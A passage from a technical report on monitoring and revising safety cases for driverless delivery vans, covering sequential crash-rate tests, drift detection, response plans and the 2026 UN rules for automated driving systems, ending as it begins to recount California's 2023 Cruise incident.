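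Researchers can still study what kinds of crash these companies have. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, made up a much smaller share of the companies' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about one-eighth as often as they were struck. Without the largest operator, the ratio was similar, at about one-seventh, but its interval ran from zero to almost one-half. These comparisons don't measure how often the vehicles crash. A fleet could have a favorable mix of crash types and still crash far too often, so the van company should publish its driverless miles by month and district alongside its crash reports.

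## Monitoring in service and revising the case

An accepted safety case describes one version of the vans in one city at one time. The software, the streets and the staff's habits change afterwards, so a crash record that compared well with human drivers may no longer describe the fleet. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed the dynamic safety case, in which engineers link parts of the argument to operating data and revise it as the data come in. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney complained of a perception that "you get it approved and then forget about it".

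### Which parts of the argument have live data

Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* describes a cycle of four steps. Engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor quantities that bear on that uncertainty, analyse whether the results change their confidence, and respond by changing the system, the case or both. They also write rules that connect the data to the argument. In one example, traffic becomes denser than the case assumed, and a program removes the branch of the argument that depends on that assumption. In another, confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, and the program gives an engineer an urgent task to re-examine the evidence.

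Only some claims can be linked to operating records. The claim that few stop signs are missing from the vans' map can be, because the vans count unmapped signs every day. But the labellers finished their work before the vans went into service, so the claim that they drew their boxes properly can't be linked to those records.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) also links the data to a model of how accidents happen, because a failed claim alone does not show engineers how much more dangerous the system has become. The model contains the events that can lead to an accident and the barriers that should prevent it, each with a probability. When new data change one of these probabilities, engineers recalculate the risk of the accident. Denney and Pai want to detect practical drift, in which staff gradually relax safety measures to get more work done and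 the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. For example, the van company might let vans drive in fog for two minutes before pulling over, instead of one, because too many deliveries were late.

In one example with invented numbers, an aircraft taxis by following the runway's centre line with a camera and a neural network. If something hides the line, a failover should disengage the network. The failover works in 24 of 32 flight tests (75%). After deployment, staff let the network stay engaged for longer, and the failover breaks its original requirement in four of ten taxi runs, which lowers the combined success rate to 30 in 42 (71%). This lower rate and more frequently hidden markings raise the estimated chance of leaving the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi runs. The risk is 1.5 times as high but stays in the same category of the risk matrix, so checking only the category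 would miss the increase. When staff also delay emergency braking, the risk reaches about 15 times its original value and exceeds the approved level, although no accident has occurred.

This works only if the company keeps measuring against the original requirement after staff have relaxed it. The example also overstates how well the failover works by counting the other six runs as successes. Elsewhere it assumes that the line was hidden on only four of the ten runs, in which case the failover was needed four times and failed every time. The van company should likewise judge its monitor only on the occasions when a van had to stop.

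### Who decides, during a trip and between trips

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) separates updates to an assurance case during a mission from updates between missions. During a mission there is usually no time for a person to decide. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) tried automatic decisions in a flight simulator, on a taxiing aircraft that had to stay within 2 metres of the centre line. A statistical model combined the camera image with a neural network's estimates to calculate the probability that the aircraft was outside that limit, and forecast this probability for the next two seconds. If the probability was 30% or more, the claim that the aircraft was taxiing safely no longer held. Software turned the results into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

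The statistical model was most useful in conditions that the network had not been trained for. When a network trained in clear weather was tested under cloud, its own position estimate revealed only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the line. The statistical model identified 99% of them, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit. Engineers set the 30% threshold by judging how to balance runway departures against needless stops.

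People revise the argument itself between missions. Asaadi and colleagues reason that its main purpose is to convince people, so it should change at defined points. Denney and colleagues add that such changes should be rare, because an argument that needs correcting after operation was invalid from the start. That is a good rule for a claim about how the detector works, but it is too strict for a claim about the city, which can become false within months.

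*AssuranceOps*, a guide from the Norwegian certification company DNV, recommends revisiting the case when the system changes, when someone detects a problem, or when new evidence affects confidence in a claim. Engineers then have to find everything else the change affects. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a software-supported process for tracing a challenge through the argument.

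Engineers can automate much of the work of checking an assurance case's claims against sensor data. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (2024), Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues did this for a team of NASA rovers that map their surroundings. They assumed in their case that two checks would each catch 99% of large position errors. They generated monitoring programs from precise requirements, one of which was that a critical warning about position quality must clear within one second. The programs send their results to the ground control software, where staff can see whether the assumptions still hold.

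### Why weekly significance tests raise false alarms

The company also needs a rule for deciding when a number has changed enough to act on. Denney and colleagues suggest raising an event's estimated probability whenever it happens more often than expected, after rounding to the nearest whole number. A fleet exactly at the limit of one injury crash per million miles has a 26% chance of two or more such crashes in the next million miles, so it would often trigger the rule. The rule is therefore acceptable for revising an estimate, but not for deciding when to stop a fleet.

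An ordinary significance test looks stricter. Each week, the company could calculate how likely that week's crashes would be if the vans were exactly at the limit, and raise an alarm if the probability were below 5%. The fleet drives about 26,000 miles a week, so at the limit it would have an injury crash in only 2.6% of weeks. Every injury crash would therefore trigger an alarm, and a fleet at the limit would have a 74% chance of at least one alarm in a year.

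Testing the whole record each week, instead of only the latest week, makes false alarms less likely, but the chance of at least one is still about 11% by the end of the first year, 16% after three years and 18% after five. If the company never stopped testing, a false alarm would eventually be certain. The 5% chance applies to a single test on a date chosen in advance, and each further test gives an unlucky run of crashes another chance to trigger an alarm.

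### A test that the company can check at any time

The company can avoid this by comparing two explanations of the record. One is that the vans have one injury crash per million miles, the most the case allows. The other is that they have three. For a Poisson process with rate r, the likelihood of k crashes in m million miles is proportional to r^k × e^(−rm). Dividing the likelihood for a rate of three by the likelihood for a rate of one gives the evidence value:

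3^k × e^(−2m)

Each crash triples this value, and each 100,000 miles without a crash reduces it by 18%. The company raises an alarm if the value reaches 20.

| Injury crashes in the first million miles | Evidence value | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | No |
| 2 | 1.2 | No |
| 3 | 3.7 | No |
| 4 | 11 | No |
| 5 | 33 | Yes |

The alarm can come sooner if the crashes do. Three in the first 100,000 miles give a value of 22.

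A bet shows why the company may check the evidence value as often as it likes. Suppose a gambler stakes £1 against the vans' claim, and the evidence value is the stake's current worth. If the vans have exactly one injury crash per million miles, the bet is fair, so the stake is worth £1 on average at any time. The gambler's chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, because otherwise the average would exceed £1. The company's chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, and lower still for a safer fleet. For a fleet exactly at the limit, it is about 3.5%, because a crash usually takes the value past 20 rather than exactly to it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), a paper on monitoring fraud detection, describes a family of such methods, which remain valid under continuous monitoring and whenever the user stops.

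The guarantee still depends on crashes being independent. If injury crashes always came in pairs but their average rate stayed the same, the lifetime chance of a false alarm would rise from 3.5% to about 16%. The company should count crashes with a shared cause as one event and set the limit on the number of events.

Four crashes in the first million miles do not raise this alarm, but they breach the safety performance indicator (SPI) that allows three. The company can use both rules if each triggers a different response. It should investigate when the SPI is breached and stop the fleet when the evidence value reaches 20.

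### How long detection takes

A higher threshold prevents false alarms, but more crashes happen before a true alarm. The table shows the average results if the vans' true rate is three injury crashes per million miles from the start.

| Alarm threshold | Limit on lifetime false-alarm chance | Miles before the alarm | Time at the fleet's present pace | Injury crashes by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
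| 10 | 10% | 2.1 million | 1.5 years | 6 |
| 20 | 5% | 2.6 million | 1.9 years | 8 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.9 million | 2.9 years | 12 |

Smaller excesses take far longer to detect. If the true rate were two crashes per million miles, twice what the company claims, the evidence value would take about 17 million miles to reach the alarm threshold of 20. At rates below about 1.8 per million, the evidence value tends to fall, so the test may never raise an alarm even if the claim is false. If the company tested against a rate of two instead of three, it would detect a doubled rate after about 8 million miles and a tripled rate after 3.0 million, the latter slightly later than when testing against three.

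A good history also delays the alarm. If the vans have three crashes in their first 3 million miles, the evidence value falls to 0.07. If an update then triples the crash rate, the fleet will drive another 4.7 million miles on average before the value reaches 20. To limit this delay, the company can reset the value to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Detecting a tripled rate then takes an average of at most about 1.9 million miles, whenever the increase begins. However, the lifetime guarantee no longer holds with resets, and a fleet at the limit would raise a false alarm about once every 27 million miles, or once in 20 years at the present pace.

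Even 1.9 million miles takes 17 months to drive, with five or six injury crashes in that time, so the company should apply the same kind of test to more common events. Suppose it tests whether the share of stop signs the camera misses has risen from 1.5% to 3%. If it has, an alarm set at 20 goes off after about 550 signs on average, and the fleet passes about 1,800 a day. The real delay would be longer, though still only days, because the vans pass the same overgrown sign many times and those misses are not independent.

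### Changes in the inputs

The company can also monitor what the cameras see, without waiting for crashes or missed signs. Solozobov distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in what the inputs mean. If the vans start delivering in the evening, the inputs change because more images are dark. If pedestrians learn that the vans always give way and start stepping out closer to them, the same image of a person at the kerb now means more danger.

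Many changes of the first kind are harmless. Financial companies often measure them with the population stability index. For each category of input, an analyst multiplies the change in its share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and adds the results. An index above 0.2 usually counts as a significant shift. If night driving rises from 20% to 50% of the vans' mileage, the index is 0.42, but this change is harmless if the detector works as well at night as by day. If electric scooters rise from 0.2% to 1% of road users, the index is only 0.013, but the vans may be misjudging the speed of every scooter.

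A shift is therefore a reason to collect evidence about performance. The company could label a few hundred of the new night images and compare the detector's misses on them with its daytime record. Stopping the fleet at every shift would interrupt service for no benefit, and Solozobov notes that repeated false alarms erode trust in the monitoring.

Monitoring inputs cannot detect the change in pedestrians' behaviour, because the images look the same. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, introducing artificial changes and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indirect indicators detected every change that altered the inputs, but missed those in which the inputs stayed the same and only their relation to fraud changed. Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence scores does not solve the problem, because the scores also become unreliable and usually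 make the model look better than it is. The best evidence for the vans would be outcomes that are known quickly, such as hard braking for people at the kerb.

### Turning field evidence into confidence

Engineers may also want to quantify how much the evidence supports a claim. Herd and Heinemann do this for their simulated traffic-cone detector using subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In tests before use, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

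Their update has two steps. The first adds the new evidence to the old. If the next ten frames include eight good ones and two violations, belief falls only from 0.956 to 0.955. The second step penalises the violations by moving a fraction of the belief to disbelief. This fraction is proportional to the disbelief that the ten frames produced, which is 2/12. If the fraction is also 2/12, belief falls to 0.80. It would then take about 7,600 good frames, or nearly 13 minutes of driving at ten frames a second, to bring belief back to 0.95.

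Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty to the starting opinion because they don't fully trust the test data, so confidence recovers faster in their simulations. In one scenario, cones hide one another, the detector misses several, and belief in the claim drops and then slowly recovers. In another, no violations occur and belief rises steadily. A short night-time drive leaves considerable uncertainty because it provides few frames.

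The calculation adds cones from the tests to frames from the simulator as if they were the same unit. The size of the drop also depends on how engineers group the frames. With groups of 20, the same two violations followed by ten good frames would reduce belief to about 0.87 instead of 0.80.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

Graydon and Holloway of NASA conducted the study of 12 earlier methods that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, and found that each could give implausible results. Herd and Heinemann's method is newer than the study, but a simple case raises the same concern about it. Suppose the detector consistently has one violation in every 100 frames. If the penalty works as above, each violation removes a twelfth of the belief, while each good frame restores less and less as the record grows. After 100,000 frames, less than three hours of driving, belief in the claim would be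 about 1%, even though the detector's performance had not changed.

Herd and Heinemann argue that the method shows which claim a violation affects and leaves an audit trail, and they suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists. Those are good reasons to show the confidence value on a dashboard, but they don't justify a threshold such as "stop below 0.8", because what 0.8 means would depend on how the frames are grouped and how long the record is.

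Asaadi and colleagues offer a better answer. They calculate confidence only in measurable properties, such as whether the aircraft is within 2 metres of the line, and then compare the result with the aircraft's true position. They object that earlier methods took their numbers from the structure of the argument and from subjective judgements, which are hard to validate. The van company could check a forecast of missed stop signs in the same way. It has no comparable check on a confidence figure of 0.80 for "the perception software meets its safety requirements", so it should report the measurements behind that claim and let assessors judge the argument.

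### Rebuilding the argument after a change

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that covers an autonomous system's design, operation and later changes. During design, engineers label the claims that will need evidence from service and estimate the cost of renewing each piece of evidence. During operation, monitors reopen a claim if an assumption fails or confidence drops below a set level. After an update, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use cost and importance to decide which evidence to renew first.

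The demonstration covers only the design stage. It models a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one limit and halts when it passes a second. One tool proved that the model of the robot's safety controller can never get stuck. Another calculated the probabilities of outcomes such as the robot running low on battery. When an engineer saves a change to the properties the second tool checks, a program reruns the analysis and rewrites that part of the argument. Engineers must still link the first tool's results by hand and add the labels for later monitoring. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave the monitors, the updates after deployment and learned components to future work.

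Automatic rewriting saves manual work, but it can also carry mistakes into the assurance case. One property in the demonstration is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its cautious mode. The formula requires only that the two occur together at some point in the mission, so a robot that ignored its first warning and obeyed its second could satisfy it. A separate check compares the robot's speed with each radiation reading, but someone who read only the generated claim could believe that the analysis had proved more than it had. When the van company generates claims automatically, an engineer should compare each one with its formula.

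There is little evidence of how these frameworks perform in service. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) reports that dynamic safety cases are still rarely applied in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of machine learning in use. Many of them propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic conditions. The mechanisms in these studies rarely connect warnings from a running system to the people accountable for it.

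### Deciding what to do with the vans

The company can make that connection by agreeing on its responses in advance. Denney and colleagues recommend improving the weak barrier or accepting the extra risk while total risk stays below the target, and stopping operation when it rises above it. A fleet on public roads can also avoid certain conditions or return to earlier software.

| What the company finds | Response | Who decides, and by when | What has to follow |
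|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs have shifted, but labelled samples show no increase in misses | Continue | A safety engineer, within a week | Update the conditions described in the case |
| An SPI breach occurs only in one place or type of weather | Restrict the ODD to exclude it | The duty safety manager, within an hour | Fix the fault and repeat the tests for that condition |
| A breach starts with a new version, and the old version does better on the same recorded scenes | Roll back the software | The duty safety manager, the same day | Find the fault and test the corrected version |
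| The evidence value for injury crashes reaches 20, or a dangerous fault could affect any van and the old version shares it | Stop the fleet | Anyone on duty can stop it, at once | Revise the case and have an independent assessor review it before restarting |

If more than one row applies, the company should follow the lowest. It should also make stopping easier than restarting, because the person on duty may have to decide within minutes on little evidence, while the people who decide on a restart can wait for more. A crash may also require a report to the authorities, whichever response the company chooses.

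Rolling back to the old software helps only if the new version caused the problem, and it undoes any fixes that came with the update. If the city has changed, the old version may perform even worse. The company should therefore run both versions on recordings from the past week before deciding whether to roll back, and restrict the vans in the meantime.

A restriction is often the best first response. The company could not tell whether version 4.2 or the heavy rain caused the collision on 6 March. Keeping the vans out of heavy rain would reduce the risk in either case while engineers replayed the collision with version 4.1. If vans also drove on in fog the next morning, the restriction should not rely on the visibility sensors that failed to stop them. A dispatcher could hold the vans at the depot whenever the airport reported poor visibility, until engineers found out why the monitor did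 not work.

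## How road vehicle authorities judge a safety case

So far the van company has judged its own safety case, and it loses money whenever the vans stand still. A vehicle authority has no such stake, but it gets most of its information about the vans from the company. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body in which governments agree technical rules for vehicles, adopted two instruments for judging an automated driving system (ADS), UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both make the safety case central.

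### One set of requirements under two treaties

The two texts have largely the same technical content but different legal effects. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose parties recognise one another's type approvals. If the Dutch authority approves a van under it, the Japanese authority can accept that approval without assessing the van again. The global regulation falls under a 1998 treaty, which also includes the United States, Canada and China. Its parties agree on common rules but do not have to accept one another's approvals.

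The parties established the global regulation by consensus on 24 June 2026, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online register of vehicle rules. Twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. A vote in favour does not change a country's law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is then expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text, and that a party that cannot do so gives written notice of the reason.

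Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so no authority can grant an approval under it yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. It will take effect when that period ends, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

### What the company has to submit

Under the general standard, the ADS must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". More specific requirements cover traffic rules, emergency vehicles, faults and the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). Neither text sets a maximum crash rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the texts rely more on the safety management system (SMS), the safety case and monitoring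 in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, sent NHTSA section-by-section comments on the draft that February. By its account, a safety case has three parts. For the vans, the system description would cover the cameras, the map, the software and the ODD. The safety concept would explain how the design controls each hazard, for example by having the monitor stop a van in fog. The third part is the argument, built from claims, arguments and evidence, so the company could largely reuse its existing diagram.

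An independent reviewer also has to examine the case. The draft did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, and the carmakers want to use their own staff who are organisationally separate from the developers. UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment. An internal reviewer knows the system and can start at once, but may be less impartial because the company decides their promotions. The van company would be wise to hire an outside reviewer for at least its first application.

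The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. In the months before adoption, delegates settled the draft's bracketed passages and changed some requirements on fallback and data recording, as the consolidated entry in GlobalAutoRegs shows.

### The vans' file goes through an assessment

Suppose the company has driven 1.5 million driverless miles in its first city without an injury crash, and now applies for approval under Regulation 185 in another country. The regulation covers goods vehicles of every size, so it applies to the company's vans.

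| Step | What the authority examines | What the operating record contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the SMS | How the company finds and controls risk | Examples of how staff handled real problems |
| Assessment of test tools | Whether simulations and other tests are credible | Real driving to compare with the simulator |
| Review of the safety case | Whether the argument and evidence support the claims | Evidence about the crash rate and the assumptions |
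| Confirmatory tests | Whether the vans behave as the case describes | Ideas for which situations to test |
| Monitoring in service | Reports of crashes, failures and trends | The main evidence |

The audit comes first because an authority has little reason to trust documents from a badly run organisation. Under guidance proposed for the regulation, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority or the testing organisation it appoints should check that the company's safety policy covers its principles and objectives, the inherent risks of an ADS, the organisational structure, evidence of commitment, and how the company involves staff in a culture of safety. A consultant could quickly write a policy that covers all of these, so this check alone is weak evidence that the company is well run.

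The operating record gives the auditor evidence that is harder to fake. The auditor could pick the morning of 7 March, when vans may have driven in fog, and ask who found out, how soon, and what changed. If nobody looked at the visibility data until April, the safety management system (SMS) failed, even if nobody was hurt. Another guidance proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, separates safety performance indicators (SPIs), which monitor the driving system, from key performance indicators, which monitor the SMS. For example, the share of stop signs that a vehicle misses is an SPI. The share of SPI breaches that the company analysed by its own deadline would be a useful key performance indicator, and an auditor can calculate it from the company's files.

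The authority must then decide how far to believe the company's tests. UN News (2026) reports that virtual tools and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. In the draft, these criteria cover the qualifications of people who work on the simulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers this excessive because what matters is whether the simulator's results are right. That is a good objection for near misses, which the authority can compare between the simulator and the road. The vans have had no injury crashes to compare, so for those the authority has to judge how the company built and checked the simulator, which makes the competence of the people who did that work relevant.

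The record first directly affects the safety claim when the authority reviews the case. At 95% confidence, 1.5 million miles without an injury crash show only that the rate was below 2.0 per million, twice the limit the company claims. A fleet exactly at the limit would have a 22% chance of producing the same record. The miles were also driven in another city, possibly with different road markings and under earlier software. The argument therefore still depends heavily on the perception tests, the monitor and the map, and the company needs new images of local signs and a new survey. The regulation does not specify how much weight the assessor should give each kind of evidence.

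The authority may then test the vans itself. The draft leaves this to each country and does not precisely define the scenarios. Suppose the authority runs 50 varied tests with hidden stop signs, children running out and artificial fog, and the vans pass them all. Treated as a random sample, 50 passes would show at 95% confidence only that the vans fail less than about 6% of such tests. That is almost no evidence about whether they crash as rarely as once per million miles. The tests are more useful for checking the company's honesty and understanding. If the case says that a van stops within a minute of entering fog and the test van drives on, the authority has found a false claim and has reason to doubt the others.

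The carmakers point out that the draft sets no time limit for this assessment and no procedure for resolving disagreements or appealing decisions. They also doubt that any authority yet has the expertise to assess safety cases at the depth required. They have an interest in a lighter review, but their doubt is reasonable, because authorities used to measuring stopping distances will now need people who can question a prior distribution or notice that a team has treated video frames as independent.

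### Which events the company must report

The operating record matters most after approval. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of reporting in the draft. The company promptly notifies the authority of critical occurrences, follows up with short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and sends periodic reports on wider trends.

What an authority learns from reports depends on which occurrences must be reported. The carmakers object to a threshold based on "medical attention", which they say could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. They also object to counting every vehicle that needs a tow, and the American crash reports support this second objection, since the van that hit a parked car on 6 March might be reportable only because it needed a tow. But a missing report can hide a fault that every van shares, which is worse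 for an authority than spending time on an unnecessary one. Recording the speed change and the injury separately would be better than raising the threshold, because the authority could then sort the reports.

Some reportable events involve no crash. One is a failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the stable state, usually a stop, that an ADS must bring the vehicle to when it cannot safely continue. A van that kept driving in fog instead of pulling over would probably qualify. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal in which SAE, the engineering standards body, noted that the text does not require a report when the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. For example, a van that stopped across a tram line in response to fog would have reached its mitigated risk condition. The company should still count such stops,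 because they are evidence against its claim that the monitor stops the van safely.

Other proposed guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, covers declining performance and bad maintenance. One draft describes a reportable performance issue as a deviation or limitation that affects the driving task within the declared ODD and presents an unreasonable risk. A sudden rise in missed stop-sign detections could meet that description even if no van had yet run a stop sign. Another draft gives failure to follow the manufacturer's repair instructions as an example of a maintenance issue. For the vans, this might mean a workshop replacing a camera without calibrating it.

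### Limiting or withdrawing an approval

The simplest limit on an approval is the ODD that the company declares. If the evidence for heavy rain is weak, the company can exclude heavy rain and apply to add it later. The carmakers want small additions to the ODD to go through without a full new approval, which seems right for a single extra street. Snow would affect the cameras, the brakes and how other road users behave, so an authority should treat adding it as a new case.

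When approved vehicles do not comply, the 1958 treaty gives most of the responsibility to the authority that approved them. If another country finds the fault, it informs that authority, which must make sure the manufacturer corrects it. If the vehicles do not meet the technical requirements, other countries may ban their sale and use until the manufacturer has corrected the fault. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a passage on the competence of authorities also applied to countries that only receive an approval. The British delegate replied that it applied only to countries that grant one, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

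Mutual recognition saves every country from repeating the assessment, but it also means that one authority's mistake affects all of them. A maker can choose where to apply and will prefer an authority that is quick and familiar. The receiving countries' best protection is access to the file and the reports from service, so disputes about the confidentiality of these documents are very important.

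### The guidance document and the proposals of October 2026

A separate document will help authorities interpret the requirements consistently. The May 2026 draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), gives explanations and examples but adds no obligations. The drafters submitted a later version on 13 November for the World Forum's session of 16 to 20 November, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

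Proposed wording on the "competent and careful human driver" would leave each maker free to interpret the phrase, as long as it explains its interpretation. A maker may compare its vehicles with data on real drivers, a model of an ideal driver, or a description of good behaviour, and the guidance gives no preference to any of these approaches. For Waymo, reasonable changes to the human benchmark moved the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 66%. A company with a worse record could choose a benchmark that its vehicles narrowly beat. An assessor should ask for the result under several benchmarks and for the company's reasons for preferring one.

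Governments were already proposing amendments when they met in Sydney in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises their papers. The European Commission wants recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet, measurable criteria for classes of occurrence, and an explicit link from problems in service to a review of the approval. It also proposes that countries recognise one another's SMS certificates, and that the rules divide responsibilities between a vehicle's maker and its operator. The recovery plans would fill a gap, because crash records give little warning of fleet-wide failures.

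The Commission also presented research on leading SPIs. The research used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers, to test how well simple measures distinguish crashes from normal driving. Time-to-collision scored 0.832, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for finding events to review, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false.

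Britain's papers list drafting faults, some of which could affect decisions. The definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent, and some requirements have no matching instruction for the assessor. Two authorities with no agreed way to check a requirement may reach different conclusions from the same file. Another British paper distinguishes remote staff who advise a vehicle from those who drive it, and raises the possibility of rules for what an ADS must do when expected help does not arrive. The van company should already have a plan for this, since a mobile network can fail across a whole district.

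Japan asked how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task from camera image to steering. These systems can adapt and need less detailed maps, but investigators may be unable to find out why one crashed. The vans' safety case relies on separate claims about perception, the map and the monitor, and an end-to-end van would have far fewer separate parts to make such claims about. Its maker would have to rely more on tests of the complete vehicle, on independent guards and on the operating record.

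A Dutch presentation, included in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), proposes that authorities check how a company manages its AI instead of testing the AI itself. The company would show that it controls its data, training and updates, and would not need a new approval for each updated model. This would suit a fleet that installs a new version every six weeks, but the authority would rely on the company's judgement that the new detector is no worse than the old one. Even a 1% doubt about that judgement can require months of further driving before the old version's record supports the new one, so the authority should at least see the comparison of the two versions when an update affects driving.

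The advocacy organisation Sentient Futures asked in May for animals to count as road users. The text already lists animal behaviours that an ADS may have to handle. Some experts wondered whether the change would require vehicles to respond to insects, and the group agreed to discuss it further.

### Flexibility without a pass mark

Supporters of the safety-case approach argue that no fixed set of tests could cover every ADS. A robotaxi and a slow delivery van face different dangers, and a company that knows the tests in advance can train its software to pass them. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, supported the draft's emphasis on performance over prescriptive rules.

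In their February comments, Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation identify a similar gap in the comparison with a human driver. Consumer Reports calls the comparison insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance says that nobody can currently measure it, and quotes NHTSA's view that the necessary data, methods and metrics do not yet exist. It also objects to the requirement that the driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions", because no driving system could guarantee that. Taken literally, the requirement would be incompatible with the vans' claim of fewer than one injury crash per million miles, which allows for some crashes.

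Consumer Reports and the carmakers disagree about who should check the safety case. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to evaluate cases or require independent experts to do so, because they may otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". The carmakers reply that American law makes the manufacturer responsible for compliance, and that NHTSA lacks both the authority and the staff to approve vehicles in advance. They nevertheless urged the United States to support the global regulation, and would accept audits of documents under a separate American rule. An audit after launch would be better than no review, but the company would already have exposed road users to the risk.

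Authorities would still need to use judgement if they set a numerical pass mark. As adopted, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, or one per 200 million miles at an average of 20 mph. To demonstrate this at 95% confidence, the van fleet would have to drive 600 million miles without a death, which would take about 440 years at its present pace. Authorities could sensibly set a figure for injuries, which they could test against the fleet's record in a few years, and review the approval against it. They would still need the rest of the case to decide whether the vans may start operating.

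The carmakers also raise a legal problem that affects the quality of the argument. In American lawsuits, the injured person's lawyers can demand internal documents, and a court might treat a company's own safety analysis as an admission. A careful company that records every defeater and residual doubt would give those lawyers material they could use against it. The alliance therefore wants legal protection for such analyses. Some protection seems justified, because a company that fears how its records will be used will write worse ones. The protection should not extend to the operating data. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to be accompanied by data on miles driven, driving outside the ODD and the use of remote help, none of which reveals how the software works.

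### Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU acted before the UN, adopting a regulation in 2022 that requires an audited SMS, tests against scenarios, checks on simulation tools and reports from service. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. As first adopted, the regulation allowed approvals only in small series and for certain uses, one of which, carrying goods within a predefined area, would fit the delivery vans. Approval covers the vehicle's design, but each member state decides where such vehicles may operate.

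Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety improves as a result. The principles are still in draft, and the government has aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. A company will be legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a vehicle with nobody in charge on board will also need a licensed operator. The Act makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, with a possible prison sentence. Such a penalty is more necessary when an authority depends on the maker's data than when it can measure everything itself.

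In the United States, the van company would certify its own vehicles. No federal standard requires it to submit a safety case, and the federal crash-reporting order covers crashes but not miles driven. If the vans had no mirrors or windscreen, the company would also need an exemption from the standards that require them. NHTSA granted Nuro, a maker of small delivery vehicles, one in 2020. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), by Covington, a law firm that advises the industry, reported in June that numerous bills before Congress could create a federal framework and reform these exemptions. Any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

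NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. According to the October papers in GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 on topics including safety cases and the SMS, and plans to accept comments for a year. Companies can ignore voluntary guidance, but a published description of a good safety case would make it harder for a company to defend a bad safety case after a crash.

California adds its own permits, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separately for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service, so its rules do not apply to the vans. Under proposals published in April 2025, the DMV would have required at least 50,000 miles of testing at one stage before a light vehicle could move to the next. Driving that far without an injury crash would show, with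 95% confidence, only that the injury crash rate was below 60 per million miles. The testing could therefore expose an obviously unsafe system, but it would be too short to show that a system is safe. The DMV's strongest power is suspending permits, which it has done.

### California's suspension of Cruise

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at around 7 mph. The human driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

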